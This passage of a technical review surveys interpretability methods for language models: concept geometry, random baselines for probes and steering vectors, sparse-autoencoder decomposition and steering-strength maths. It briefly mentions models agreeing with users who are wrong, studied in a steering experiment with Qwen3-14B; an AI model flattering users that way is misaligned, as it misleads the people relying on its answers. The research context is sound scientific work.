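To find M, they assume that a random vocabulary word's reading on one concept is uncorrelated with its reading on any causally separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French should tell us almost nothing about whether it refers to a woman. Given a full set of d separable concepts, this assumption fixes M up to one scale factor per concept. Setting those factors equal gives M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Using this inner product is equivalent to taking ordinary dot products after whitening the output vectors with g(y) = Σ^(−1/2)(γ(y)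 − γ̄), where γ̄ is their average.

Park and colleagues tested this on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but the exceptions are more informative. Verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, perhaps because those two languages have similar capitalisation rules.

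They also computed each concept's direction with one word pair left out, then checked whether that pair pointed the same way. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than random word pairs did. High dimensionality cannot explain this result, since it makes chance alignment rarer.

Steering with the gender vector on the prompt "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In a test of side effects, adding the vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

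### Hierarchies and simplices

Many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such attributes and identifies each with a set of tokens. An attribute z is subordinate to w if z's tokens are a subset of w's, as mammals are a subset of animals. A steering vector must now satisfy a stricter condition. The "animal" vector has to make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat", or of mammals against birds.

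Adding a vector ℓ to the final activation changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by ℓ·(g(dog) − g(cat)). If this change must be zero for any two animal words, all animal words have the same dot product with ℓ. By the same argument, all other words also have the same dot product with ℓ, and a suitable choice of origin makes it 0. Park and colleagues then scale ℓ so that its dot product with each animal word equals its squared length. Every animal word then projects exactly onto the tip of the resulting "animal" vector.

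The paper derives hierarchical orthogonality from this. If p is the vector of a parent category and c the vector of a child category, then p·(c − p) = 0. The "mammal" vector is thus the "animal" vector plus a perpendicular part specific to mammals, so the two vectors are not perpendicular to each other. The difference between "bird" and "mammal" is also perpendicular to "animal", and to the difference between "animal" and "plant".

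A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, is represented by the convex hull of the values' vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them. If the model can give the values any combination of probabilities, this shape is a simplex, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four.

The main experiments used the whitened output vectors of Gemma-2B, which have 2,048 dimensions. WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, supplied 593 noun and 364 verb categories. Plots of animal words showed the predicted right angles and simplices.

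### The same shapes from random data

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, ICLR 2025) argues that these results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. It starts with whitening, which it describes as making the vocabulary vectors as orthogonal to one another as possible.

Whitened vectors have the identity matrix as covariance, so for a fixed token y, the average of (g(y)·g(y′))² over all tokens y′ is ‖g(y)‖², which itself averages d over the vocabulary. If the vectors have similar lengths, close to √d, the average squared cosine is d/d² = 1/d. The typical cosine between two tokens' vectors is then 1/√d, or 0.022 in Gemma-2B, whatever the model has learned. Random directions have the same typical cosine without any whitening.

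Golechha and colleagues' argument about simplices does not depend on whitening. The convex hull of k random points has at most k − 1 dimensions, so when k is smaller than d, the hull has no volume in d-dimensional space and another random point has zero probability of falling inside it. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi to show that even with more categories than dimensions, the number of categories would have to be astronomically large before one fell inside the hull of the others. Being a simplex is also a weak property, since three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, which random points almost never do.

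They ran the original code on three kinds of data that should not show the predicted geometry:

- They had ChatGPT list words for six emotions. The "joy" words clustered around zero on the "sadness" axis, where Golechha and colleagues expected negative values for an opposite.
- They made five nonsense categories of about 100 words each. One began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories showed the same right angles and also formed simplices.
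- They replaced the trained output vectors with random, untrained ones. The animal categories still produced both patterns.

### An invented hierarchy of six tokens

Golechha and colleagues also give an example with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening can then make the six token vectors exactly perpendicular, and we can scale them to length 1. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". These words are meaningless, and the grouping isn't based on any text.

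Let the vector for each category be the average of its tokens, so that blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and lant = a.

- The product blegg·lant is 1/3, and blegg·blegg is 3/9 = 1/3. Their difference, blegg·(lant − blegg), is 0.
- The products blegg·lant and blegg·nant are both 1/3, so blegg·(lant − nant) = 0.
- Since rube is perpendicular to a and b, (blegg − rube)·(lant − nant) = 0 as well.

The published version uses the sum a + b + c instead of the average, so the first relation fails because the dot product is 1 − 3 = −2 rather than 0. The average fits Park and colleagues' definition, which requires each token's dot product with the category vector to equal that vector's squared length. With this correction, the example works for any way of sorting the six tokens into a hierarchy.

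Real vocabularies have more tokens than the activation space has dimensions. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens, so its output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Golechha and colleagues therefore expect the relations to hold only up to errors of order 1/√d.

This example doesn't contradict the theorem, since an invented hierarchy satisfies both its conditions and its conclusion. But the example does undermine using observed right angles to infer that the model has learned a semantic hierarchy.

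### Shared tokens, not random angles

Near-orthogonality alone does not explain why the relations hold, though. Suppose the parent vector p and child vector c were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long. Then p·(c − p) = −‖p‖², and the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71. Hierarchical orthogonality requires that cosine to be zero, so the parent and child must overlap enough that p·c = ‖p‖². When Park, Choe and colleagues paired each category with a randomly chosen "parent", the cosines were indeed far from zero.

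The overlap can come from shared tokens. Suppose the parent vector p averages N tokens and the child vector c averages n of the same tokens. If token vectors are nearly perpendicular with squared length d, then p·c ≈ d/N and ‖p‖² ≈ d/N, so p·(c − p) ≈ 0. Park, Choe and colleagues give this derivation themselves. The reasoning is the same as in the six-token example, except that the token vectors are only approximately perpendicular.

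Golechha had published an earlier critique online, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. Kiho Park replied and conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. A revised version of the paper added several. One control shuffles the output vectors among the tokens, which keeps the set of vectors and the nesting of categories but removes any connection to meaning. Another estimates each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its tokens, so the tokens used for a child category are no longer all among those used for its parent.

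| Measurement in Gemma-2B | Real output vectors | Shuffled output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out words projected onto their category's vector (theory: 1) | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine of p and c − p, all tokens (theory: 0) | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Cosine of p and c − p, separate 70% samples (theory: 0) | Near 0 | About −0.2 |
| Cosine between sibling categories, such as bird and mammal (theory: positive) | Positive | Near 0 |

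Shuffling makes no difference when all tokens are included, as Golechha and colleagues would predict, but it does when the parent and child vectors are computed from separate samples. The shuffled vectors' cosine of −0.2 is about what shared tokens alone should produce. The product p·c still averages d/N, but ‖p‖² rises to d/(0.7N) because the parent vector averages fewer tokens. The resulting cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many tokens as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. The real vectors avoid this shift, presumably because words in a real category share a component that remains in any sample of them.

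This is good evidence that the categories have their own directions, but weaker evidence that those directions are orthogonal. If category vectors are plain averages and the subcategories divide the parent's tokens among them, the products p·(c − p), where p is the parent's vector and c is a subcategory's, always add up to zero when weighted by subcategory size. A near-zero average is therefore guaranteed, and only individual cosines close to zero can support the theorem. Park, Choe and colleagues used a method that also corrects for variance within each category, but they describe its results as similar to averages.

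The clearest evidence comes from held-out words. The researchers fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The projections were near 1 for the real vectors and near 0 for the shuffled ones, since a random category has nothing to carry over to new words. Most WordNet categories therefore do have a direction in the output vectors that extends to unseen members.

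Removing the whitening step, by contrast, provides little evidence, because the right angles should disappear both if the causal inner product is the correct one and if whitening creates the pattern. They do disappear. In the comparison described earlier, Acharya and colleagues found no difference between real whitening and a version that used random axes, which gives some reason to doubt that the whitened axes are special.

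### How the plots were built

The two-dimensional plots are weak evidence for either side. A commenter on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* noticed that the words used to compute the "mammal" direction are also used to compute the "animal" direction, so mammal words score high on both axes by construction. The code also seemed to remove the "animal" component from the vertical axis, which makes the axes perpendicular whatever the data. The commenter added that the nonsense plots used the same method, and asked why anyone would expect them to look different.

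The emotion plot has a similar problem. According to Park, its axes came from "sadness" and from all emotions together, so it didn't estimate a "joy" vector. When Park computed one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with "sadness" was 0.22, ten times the chance level of 0.022, so the two vectors are not orthogonal. The positive cosine fits the hierarchical theory, in which both vectors share an "emotion" component, but the critics expected opposites to have a negative cosine.

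The simplices look less universal when we consider their size. One reader of the earlier critique repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again found simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. This is expected from averaging, because the average of N unrelated whitened vectors in d dimensions has a length of about √(d/N). For 100 tokens in Gemma-2B, that is 4.5, compared with about 45 for a typical single token. Averaging does not shrink a component common to all the words in a category.

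### Consequences for steering

Orthogonality between opposite concepts does not rule out steering both ways, although Golechha and colleagues conclude that a transformation in which opposites look orthogonal makes this impossible. If j and s are perpendicular unit vectors for joy and sadness, adding j − s raises the joy reading by 1 and lowers the sadness reading by 1, and subtracting it does the reverse. Orthogonality only means that subtracting sadness does not by itself add joy. Golechha and colleagues describe an email exchange in which the original researchers argued that some contexts should make both "joy" and "sad" more likely, so the two need not be opposed. The critics remained concerned about what this means for steering.

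Park, Choe and colleagues tested for side effects by adding the difference between the vectors for two parent categories to the final activation. Moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, and a shift of that size changes the odds between two words by a factor of more than three. Steering therefore still had side effects on individual word pairs, though they nearly cancelled on average.

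The test is also easier to pass than it seems. The researchers estimated these vectors from all the tokens in each category, including those on which they measured the effect. Because they added the vector at the final layer, the change in log-odds is the vector's dot product with fixed output vectors, so it is the same for every prompt. Neither the theory nor this critique covers the middle layers, so neither settles whether steering works there.

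### Better evidence of structure

Golechha and colleagues suggest that evidence of orthogonality would require overlaps clearly smaller than 1/√d. A single small cosine proves little, but a large set is more useful. Among 100 independent pairs of random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine would nearly always be between 0.018 and 0.026, so a value of 0.01 would be strong evidence that something makes the directions closer to orthogonal than chance would. This test would require very accurate estimates of the directions, because sampling noise adds random overlaps.

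This standard suits claims that two separate concepts are perpendicular. Claims about hierarchies should be compared with a shuffle that keeps the sizes and overlaps of the categories. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) describes two further controls. One generates random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the data. The other permutes each coordinate separately, which preserves the distribution of each coordinate's values but destroys the correlations between coordinates. A pattern that exceeds both controls cannot come from the mean and covariance alone or from the coordinate distributions alone, though it could still come from the two combined.

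The useful test for simplices is whether held-out words cluster at the corners. The theory predicts that they do, but Park acknowledges that they are somewhat dispersed in practice. Research on neural collapse gives an independent reason to expect this clustering in trained networks. In neural collapse, a classifier's final-layer representations of each category converge to a corner of a simplex. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews this research and its extensions to next-token prediction.

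Even structure that passes these tests may have a simple origin. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) observes that words close together in WordNet appear together more often in text. It proves that, under mild conditions, this is enough for word2vec, a much simpler method of learning word vectors, to separate broad branches of the hierarchy first and finer ones later. The same pattern appears in Gemma-2B's output vectors. If it has the same origin there, the hierarchy would be a real property of the vectors, learned from how often words appear together.

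## Random controls for probes and steering

Nonsense categories passed the original tests of hierarchical geometry because those tests lacked a comparison with random data. Probes and steering vectors need such a comparison too. For probes, part of the comparison can be calculated from a theorem that gives the number of arbitrary labellings a linear classifier can fit.

### Cover's counting theorem

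Take N points in n dimensions and label each one positive or negative, which can be done in 2^N ways. A labelling is linearly separable if some hyperplane through the origin has all the positive points on one side and all the negative points on the other. Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 gives the number of separable labellings:

C(N, n) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

The points only need to be in general position, meaning that any n of them (or all of them, if there are fewer than n) are linearly independent.

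The proof adds one point at a time. Suppose N points have C(N, n) separable labellings, and add a point p. Each old labelling allows at least one label for p, given by the side of the separating hyperplane on which p falls. It allows both labels exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through p, because a slight tilt then puts p on either side. Hyperplanes through p correspond to hyperplanes in the n − 1 dimensions perpendicular to p, so C(N, n−1) of the old labellings allow both labels. Therefore C(N+1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

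When N is at most n, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^(N−1), so all 2^N labellings are separable. When N = 2n, it includes the first half of the coefficients, so exactly half of the labellings are separable. A bias term acts as one more coordinate, so n becomes n + 1.

A linear probe with 4,096 dimensions can separate 500 examples under any labelling, including a random one, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence of a concept. This remains true up to 4,096 examples. The share of labellings that are separable falls sharply around 8,192 examples, from about 98% at 8,000 to about 1% at 8,400.

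The training data also leave much of the probe's direction undetermined. The 500 examples span at most 500 dimensions, so at least 3,596 dimensions are perpendicular to all of them. Adding any vector from those dimensions to the probe's weights leaves every training score unchanged. Two probes with perfect training accuracy can therefore be almost perpendicular.

General position is a weak requirement. If activations lay exactly in a 100-dimensional subspace, n would be 100 and hardly any labelling of 500 points would be separable. But even tiny variation in the other directions would restore separability. A hyperplane that depends on such variation needs very large weights, so regularisation, which penalises large weights, keeps the probe from learning such a hyperplane.

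### Separating one point from millions

The stochastic separation theorems apply to much larger sets of points but give a weaker guarantee. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) shows that, with a probability above 99%, a hyperplane can separate each of 2.7 million random points in a 100-dimensional unit ball from all the others.

Most of the ball's volume lies near its surface, so a typical point x has a length close to 1. A hyperplane perpendicular to x and 0.71 from the centre cuts off a cap containing x. The cap holds less than one part in 10^15 of the ball's volume, so other points almost never fall in it.

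Cover's formula implies that practically no random labelling of the same 2.7 million points is linearly separable. Stochastic separation therefore matters for a direction that picks out a single prompt or error, and much less for a probe that separates two classes of similar size.

Unlike Cover's theorem, these results need assumptions about the distribution. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, assume that the distribution has no heavy tails and that no region of small volume has a large probability. The second assumption still allows very uneven distributions. In 100 dimensions, a random point is separable from any 828,180 given points in the ball with 99% probability, even if the density exceeds the uniform density by a factor of three trillion in places. The relevant dimension is that of the data, which can be much smaller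 than the number of coordinates.

Language models can violate the second assumption. In models that add no position information to the input embedding, every occurrence of "the" has the same input vector. A single point then has substantial probability, and no hyperplane can separate one occurrence from another.

### Held-out examples, random labels and new data

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often real activations are linearly separable by training linear classifiers, with heavy penalties for errors, on six datasets and 28 layers. The classifiers reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 dataset–layer pairs (90.5%). Training did not always converge, so this may be an undercount.

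The check used only real labels, so it cannot show whether the model represents a concept or the space is large enough to fit any labels. Accuracy on held-out examples, which the probe has not seen, can show this. Two of the datasets, Cities (statements about where cities are) and HateXplain (hate speech), were each separable in 26 of the 28 layers. In the main experiments on six models, the best layer's held-out accuracy was 98.8–99.9% for Cities but only 74–79% for HateXplain.

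Testing a probe on held-out examples addresses Cover's objection. If the labels are coin flips, the training labels carry no information about the held-out labels, so the probe's expected held-out accuracy is 50% in any number of dimensions. With 500 held-out examples, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, so even 60% accuracy would be more than four standard deviations above chance.

The held-out examples must cover different subjects from the training examples, though. If statements about Paris appear on both sides of the split, a probe can succeed by recognising Paris. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Cities and on CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, keeping all statements about a given city or subject on the same side. Average best-layer accuracy was 99.4% for Cities and 85.8% for CounterFact, no lower than with ordinary splits. But on CounterFact,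 their method's 1.9-point lead over a nonlinear alternative disappeared.

Random-label tasks measure this kind of recognition directly. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested 25 language models with a version introduced by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019. They gave each distinct word form one random label for all its occurrences. A probe can label a new occurrence correctly by memorizing the word's label, but the labels follow no grammatical pattern it could learn. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control.

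For inflection, such as singular versus plural, accuracy was usually above 0.9 and selectivity was 0.4–0.6, so memorising individual words cannot account for the result. For word identity, which groups "walk" with "walked", accuracy in early layers was often 0.8–1.0 but selectivity was near zero. Li and Subramani attribute this to surface correlations. The low selectivity is unsurprising, because recognising the word form solves both the real task and the control.

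Neither control detects a correlate that is present throughout the dataset. Detecting one requires data in which the concept and its correlate don't always occur together. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a subspace that seemed to represent whether a piece of arithmetic was true, since changing it could turn wrong predictions into right ones. On held-out samples, a probe of this subspace recovered the model's own prediction perfectly but the true answer only at chance, so the subspace represented what the model was about to answer.

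### How well a random direction reads a concept

Good held-out accuracy shows that a direction carries information about the concept, but many other directions may carry it too. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues projected activations onto one random direction per layer and trained a classifier on that single number. Over 11 tasks and four models, held-out accuracy averaged 66–68% across layers, compared with about 50% for guessing. Directions from trained probes reached 93–97%. The random directions reached 87–95% at the best layer, but choosing the best layer means reporting the highest result from many random draws.

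Random directions can separate two classes in any number of dimensions. Let δ be the difference between the class means and T the total variance within a class, summed over all d dimensions. Along a random unit vector, the means are typically ‖δ‖/√d apart, and the spread within a class is typically √(T/d). The ratio is ‖δ‖/√T, which does not depend on d. A random direction therefore separates the classes fairly well whenever ‖δ‖ is comparable to √T. The right baseline for a probe direction is the accuracy of random directions on the same data, which may be well above 50%.

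### Four kinds of random direction

A steering vector might change a model's behaviour simply because it disturbs the model. The usual control is to add random vectors of the same length and compare the effects. Researchers can draw these vectors in several ways, each of which preserves a different property of the steering vector.

| Control | Construction | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | A draw with every direction equally likely | Length only |
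| Covariance-matched | The difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations | How much activations vary in each direction |
| Principal-subspace | A random combination of the top few principal components | The subspace where activations vary most |
| Sign-shuffled | The average of the real pair differences, each multiplied by +1 or −1 at random | The examples and the calculation, but not the consistent link to the label |

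The isotropic control is the easiest to beat. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed the layer-6 activations of about two million tokens in GPT-2 small and found that covariance-matched directions changed the next-token probabilities more than isotropic ones did. This agrees with Scherbakov and colleagues' later finding that middle layers cancel less of a push along directions in which activations already vary.

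Using covariance-matched displacements as a better control than isotropic ones changed a conclusion about sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and earlier work had found that the errors altered GPT-2's predictions far more than isotropic displacements of equal length, which had looked pathological. When the errors were compared with covariance-matched displacements instead, the difference nearly vanished at layer 6, though it varied between layers. All the autoencoders' feature directions had more effect than isotropic directions, but some had less than covariance-matched ones.

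Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier control that pushed each activation towards a random one. This push also subtracts part of the original activation, and that subtraction accounted for much of the effect.

### SteerCheck

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared three of these controls on the same steering vector, a difference of means intended to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. They measured its effect as the average shift in the model's preference between two answers over 128 test items. They scaled every direction until it changed predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees.

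| Direction | Effect (95th percentile for controls) | Controls that beat the real vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vector | 4.23 | – | – |
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Top-eight principal subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 |
| Sign-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 |

The real vector outperformed the isotropic and principal-subspace controls at the 1% significance level set in advance, but not the sign-shuffled control (p = 0.016).

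This failure is hard to interpret, because many sign-shuffled directions resemble the real vector. A quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with it, and the four that beat it had cosines from 0.80 to 0.93. Let dᵢ be the difference within pair i, and u the unit vector along the average difference. With n pairs, the shuffled average has a typical component of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n along u and a typical length of rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of about

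A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more pairs does not help. For this vector, A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.577. If every pair differs by the same vector, A is 1 and about half of the shuffled directions are identical to the real one. The control is therefore least useful when the pairs differ most consistently. Luo and colleagues keep the failed result because the overlap does not invalidate the p-value, and they recommend reporting A beside it.

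They also grouped all 960 control directions by their cosine with the real vector. On average, directions with a cosine near 0 had 29% of its effect, those near 0.30 had 73%, and those near 0.90 had 97%. Outperforming isotropic directions therefore shows that direction matters, but not that this vector is the concept's unique direction, since the vectors near 0.30 had most of its effect despite being more than 70° away. These figures come from one behaviour, layer and model. They also combine the three controls, and nearly all the directions near 0.30 came from the two that keep some of the data's structure.

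The isotropic random directions had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so the average would be zero if effects were proportional to the added vector. Some of the shift must therefore come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction, which happened to favour the desired answer. Disturbance cannot explain the real vector's effect, however, because reversing that vector changed the score by −3.90.

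A stricter version of the test also required the least responsive items to do better with the vector than with the controls, and the vector failed this against all three controls. A vector for switching from English to French did pass the stricter test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but it no longer passed in either model when the assumption that the two members of a pair are exchangeable was relaxed slightly.

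The most damaging result came from a test on 64 new facts. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each fact, one with a user who was wrong and one with a user who was right, and tested vectors in two models with two scoring methods. Steering raised the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. Those vectors may have made the models contradict the user rather than be truthful. Comparing them with random directions only on prompts where the user was wrong would not have revealed this.

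### Many vectors, one effect

Theory gives a reason to expect several vectors to steer equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) starts from the first-order effect on the output of adding a small vector αv to an activation. This effect is αJv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. Shafran and Geva's finding that sensitivity is concentrated in a few dozen directions suggests that many vectors nearly satisfy this condition. But those directions change with the context, so v and v + v₀ can be exactly equivalent only if Jv₀ = 0 in every context.

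Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular unit vectors to steering vectors for five traits in two models. The average differences in the steered text were usually below 0.2 standard deviations. This result is weaker evidence if the original vectors were long. Adding a perpendicular unit vector to a vector of length 10 turns it by only about 6°, so the text should change little.

They also compared difference-of-means vectors with principal components. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the steered outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This similarity would be strong evidence that the steering direction is not unique if each vector clearly changed sentiment by itself, but it would be unsurprising if neither did.

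### Random controls across models

Steering has passed random-direction controls in many models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To pass, a vector for Paris, for example, had to make Paris-related words more likely relative to Tokyo-related ones, the Tokyo vector had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, and chose that fraction and the layer using concepts other than the ones they tested.

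In five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, 71–100% of 24 concepts passed. The average effect was also significantly positive in each of the five larger models, from 24 to 72 billion parameters. With only one hand-picked layer and strength, the pass rate in the Qwen3 series varied between 25% and 88%, so a failure at a single setting is weak evidence that a concept cannot be steered.

Ablation, which removes the component of an activation along a direction, shows an even larger difference between concept and random directions. Henry (2026) reports in *Geometric Evolution Maps* that ablating concept directions reduced the separation between classes by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The study covered 17 concepts and 29 models, and in every case ablating the concept direction reduced the separation more than ablating any of the ten random directions.

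The ratio of nearly a thousand is weaker evidence than it looks because a random direction in d dimensions contains on average only 1/d of any vector's squared length. Ablating it therefore removes very little, and the ratio grows with the model's width. For this reason, Henry does not treat the ratio as an effect size. The concept direction was also a difference of class means, so removing it should bring those means closer together. A covariance-matched control would be a stricter test, and a change in the model's answers would be better evidence that the model uses the direction.

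### Random directions with a trained strength

Random directions can steer well if the steering strength varies with the context. Hsu and colleagues replaced the fixed strength α with one computed from the current activation h, α = c·h + b. They trained the vector c and the constant b at each layer on ten examples per task and kept the steering direction fixed. The table gives average success over 11 tasks, including translation and step-by-step reasoning.

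| Direction | Strength | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a probe | Fixed | 51.3% | 65.1% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Random | Fixed | 22.9% | 32.0% | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| From a probe | Context-dependent | 58.9% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 88.0% |
| Random | Context-dependent | 46.5% | 72.4% | 63.1% | 65.6% |

On six of the tasks, random directions with a trained strength were competitive with the probe directions. Changing a single coordinate per layer worked about as well as a random direction.

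This result does not make ordinary steering vectors meaningless, because random directions did far worse when the strength was fixed. When the strength is trained, the information about the task can come from c, which has as many entries as the activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, c and b total about 100,000 trained numbers over 28 layers. They determine when to steer, how strongly and with which sign, and later layers can respond to that pattern even if the direction has no prior meaning. Researchers who train the strength should therefore train it for random directions too before crediting the concept direction with the result.

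### The sparse-autoencoder recovery test

Another kind of control is to check what a successful steering vector contains. If a vector represents a concept, we might expect a sparse autoencoder to break it down into features that include the one for that concept. Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested this for 950 concepts, with four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.12% for 20 features picked at random from a dictionary of 16,384. No combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The gradient-trained vectors, which had the largest effects on behaviour, were nearly perpendicular to the matching features.

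The problem could lie in the autoencoder. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, passed a working steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, through an autoencoder for the same model. Four of the steering vector's five strongest features were also among the top five for a vector of zeros. The strongest feature had a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros.

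An autoencoder learns constants that balance the offset shared by all activations. A difference of means lacks that offset, so the constants dominate the output, and lengthening the vector does not restore the offset. Autoencoder features also cannot be negative, but a steering vector may work partly by suppressing features. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the negative examples, and the autoencoder sets such features to zero. It can also show an unrelated feature as active because that feature points away from a suppressed one.

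A steering vector passed straight through the encoder can thus fail Shukla's test even if it represents its concept well. It is harder to dismiss the finding that the gradient-trained vectors are nearly perpendicular to the dictionary's directions, since comparing two directions does not require the encoder. But two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.1 would look nearly perpendicular even though it is five times the chance level. Also, if many directions have the same effect on the output, a vector trained only to change the output need not match the dictionary's direction.

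Recovery sometimes succeeds. The forum post *symbol concept dissociation in sae steering* examines a direction that controls neuroticism. Eleven of the 32 features most aligned with it were related to the concept, and a version of the direction rebuilt from its 32 largest components still steered the model.

The recovery failure is therefore stronger evidence against this use of autoencoders than against the steering vectors. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the results, which keeps the shared offset in the autoencoder's input and allows negative coefficients. It would also help to run a positive control by adding a known feature to one set of activations, computing the difference of means, and checking whether the test finds that feature. If the test finds it, a failure on real steering vectors would be much stronger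 evidence that they lack the matching features.

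## Changes in angle and length when a vector is added

Several of the studies above set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length. Adding a vector turns an activation towards the concept and changes its length, and both effects depend on the activation's original length.

### One coefficient, different doses

Let h be an activation of length r, and let c be its cosine with the unit concept direction s. We can split h into a part along s and a perpendicular part, h = rc·s + r√(1 − c²)·v, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to s. Adding αs changes only the first part:

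h + αs = (rc + α)·s + r√(1 − c²)·v.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the new length is L = √(r² + 2αrc + α²), and the new cosine with s is (rc + α)/L.

An activation perpendicular to the concept has c = 0. With α = 50, such an activation of length r = 100 grows to 112 and turns 27° toward the concept, giving a cosine of 0.45. One of length r = 50 grows to 71 and turns 45°, giving a cosine of 0.71. The same coefficient therefore turns the shorter activation much further.

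The result also depends on the initial cosine. With r = 100 and c = −0.3, adding 50 gives a cosine of only 0.21, and the length falls slightly, to 97. Addition shortens any activation that points away from the concept, as long as α is below 2r|c|.

Very large strengths have diminishing returns. At c = 0, raising α from r to 2r increases the cosine from 0.71 to 0.89, but it also increases the length from 1.41r to 2.24r and makes the original activation a smaller share of the total. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a theoretical analysis of next-token probabilities, describes a useful middle range of strengths in which off-target tokens are already becoming less likely and target tokens are still becoming more likely.

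If α is a fixed multiple k of the activation's length, r cancels and the new cosine is (c + k)/√(1 + 2kc + k²). Xenos and colleagues varied k from 0 to 1, which gives cosines from 0 to 0.71 when c = 0. Wu and colleagues point out that if researchers add the raw difference of means without scaling it to unit length, the length of the added vector also depends on the distance between the means.

Even this scaling doesn't give every token the same final cosine. At k = 0.5, activations with initial cosines of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 end at 0.21, 0.45 and 0.64. To bring every token to a chosen cosine γ, α must depend on c as well. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, derive the formula:

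α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

The new length is then r√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²). If an activation starts perpendicular to s, raising its cosine with s to 0.3 lengthens it by 5%, to 0.5 by 15%, and to 0.7 by 40%.

### What the next normalisation layer removes

In Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, each attention or feed-forward block receives a copy of the residual stream normalised by RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, which sets its length to √d, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Adding αs to h therefore affects the next block's input through the change in angle but not the change in length. For example, h + αs and 2(h + αs) give the block the same input.

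Vu and Nguyen (2025) conclude in *Angular Steering* that adding a vector before normalisation amounts to rotating the activation by less than 180° in the plane of h and s. This is correct for the input to each block, but the residual stream keeps its new length because the block adds its output to the unnormalised vector.

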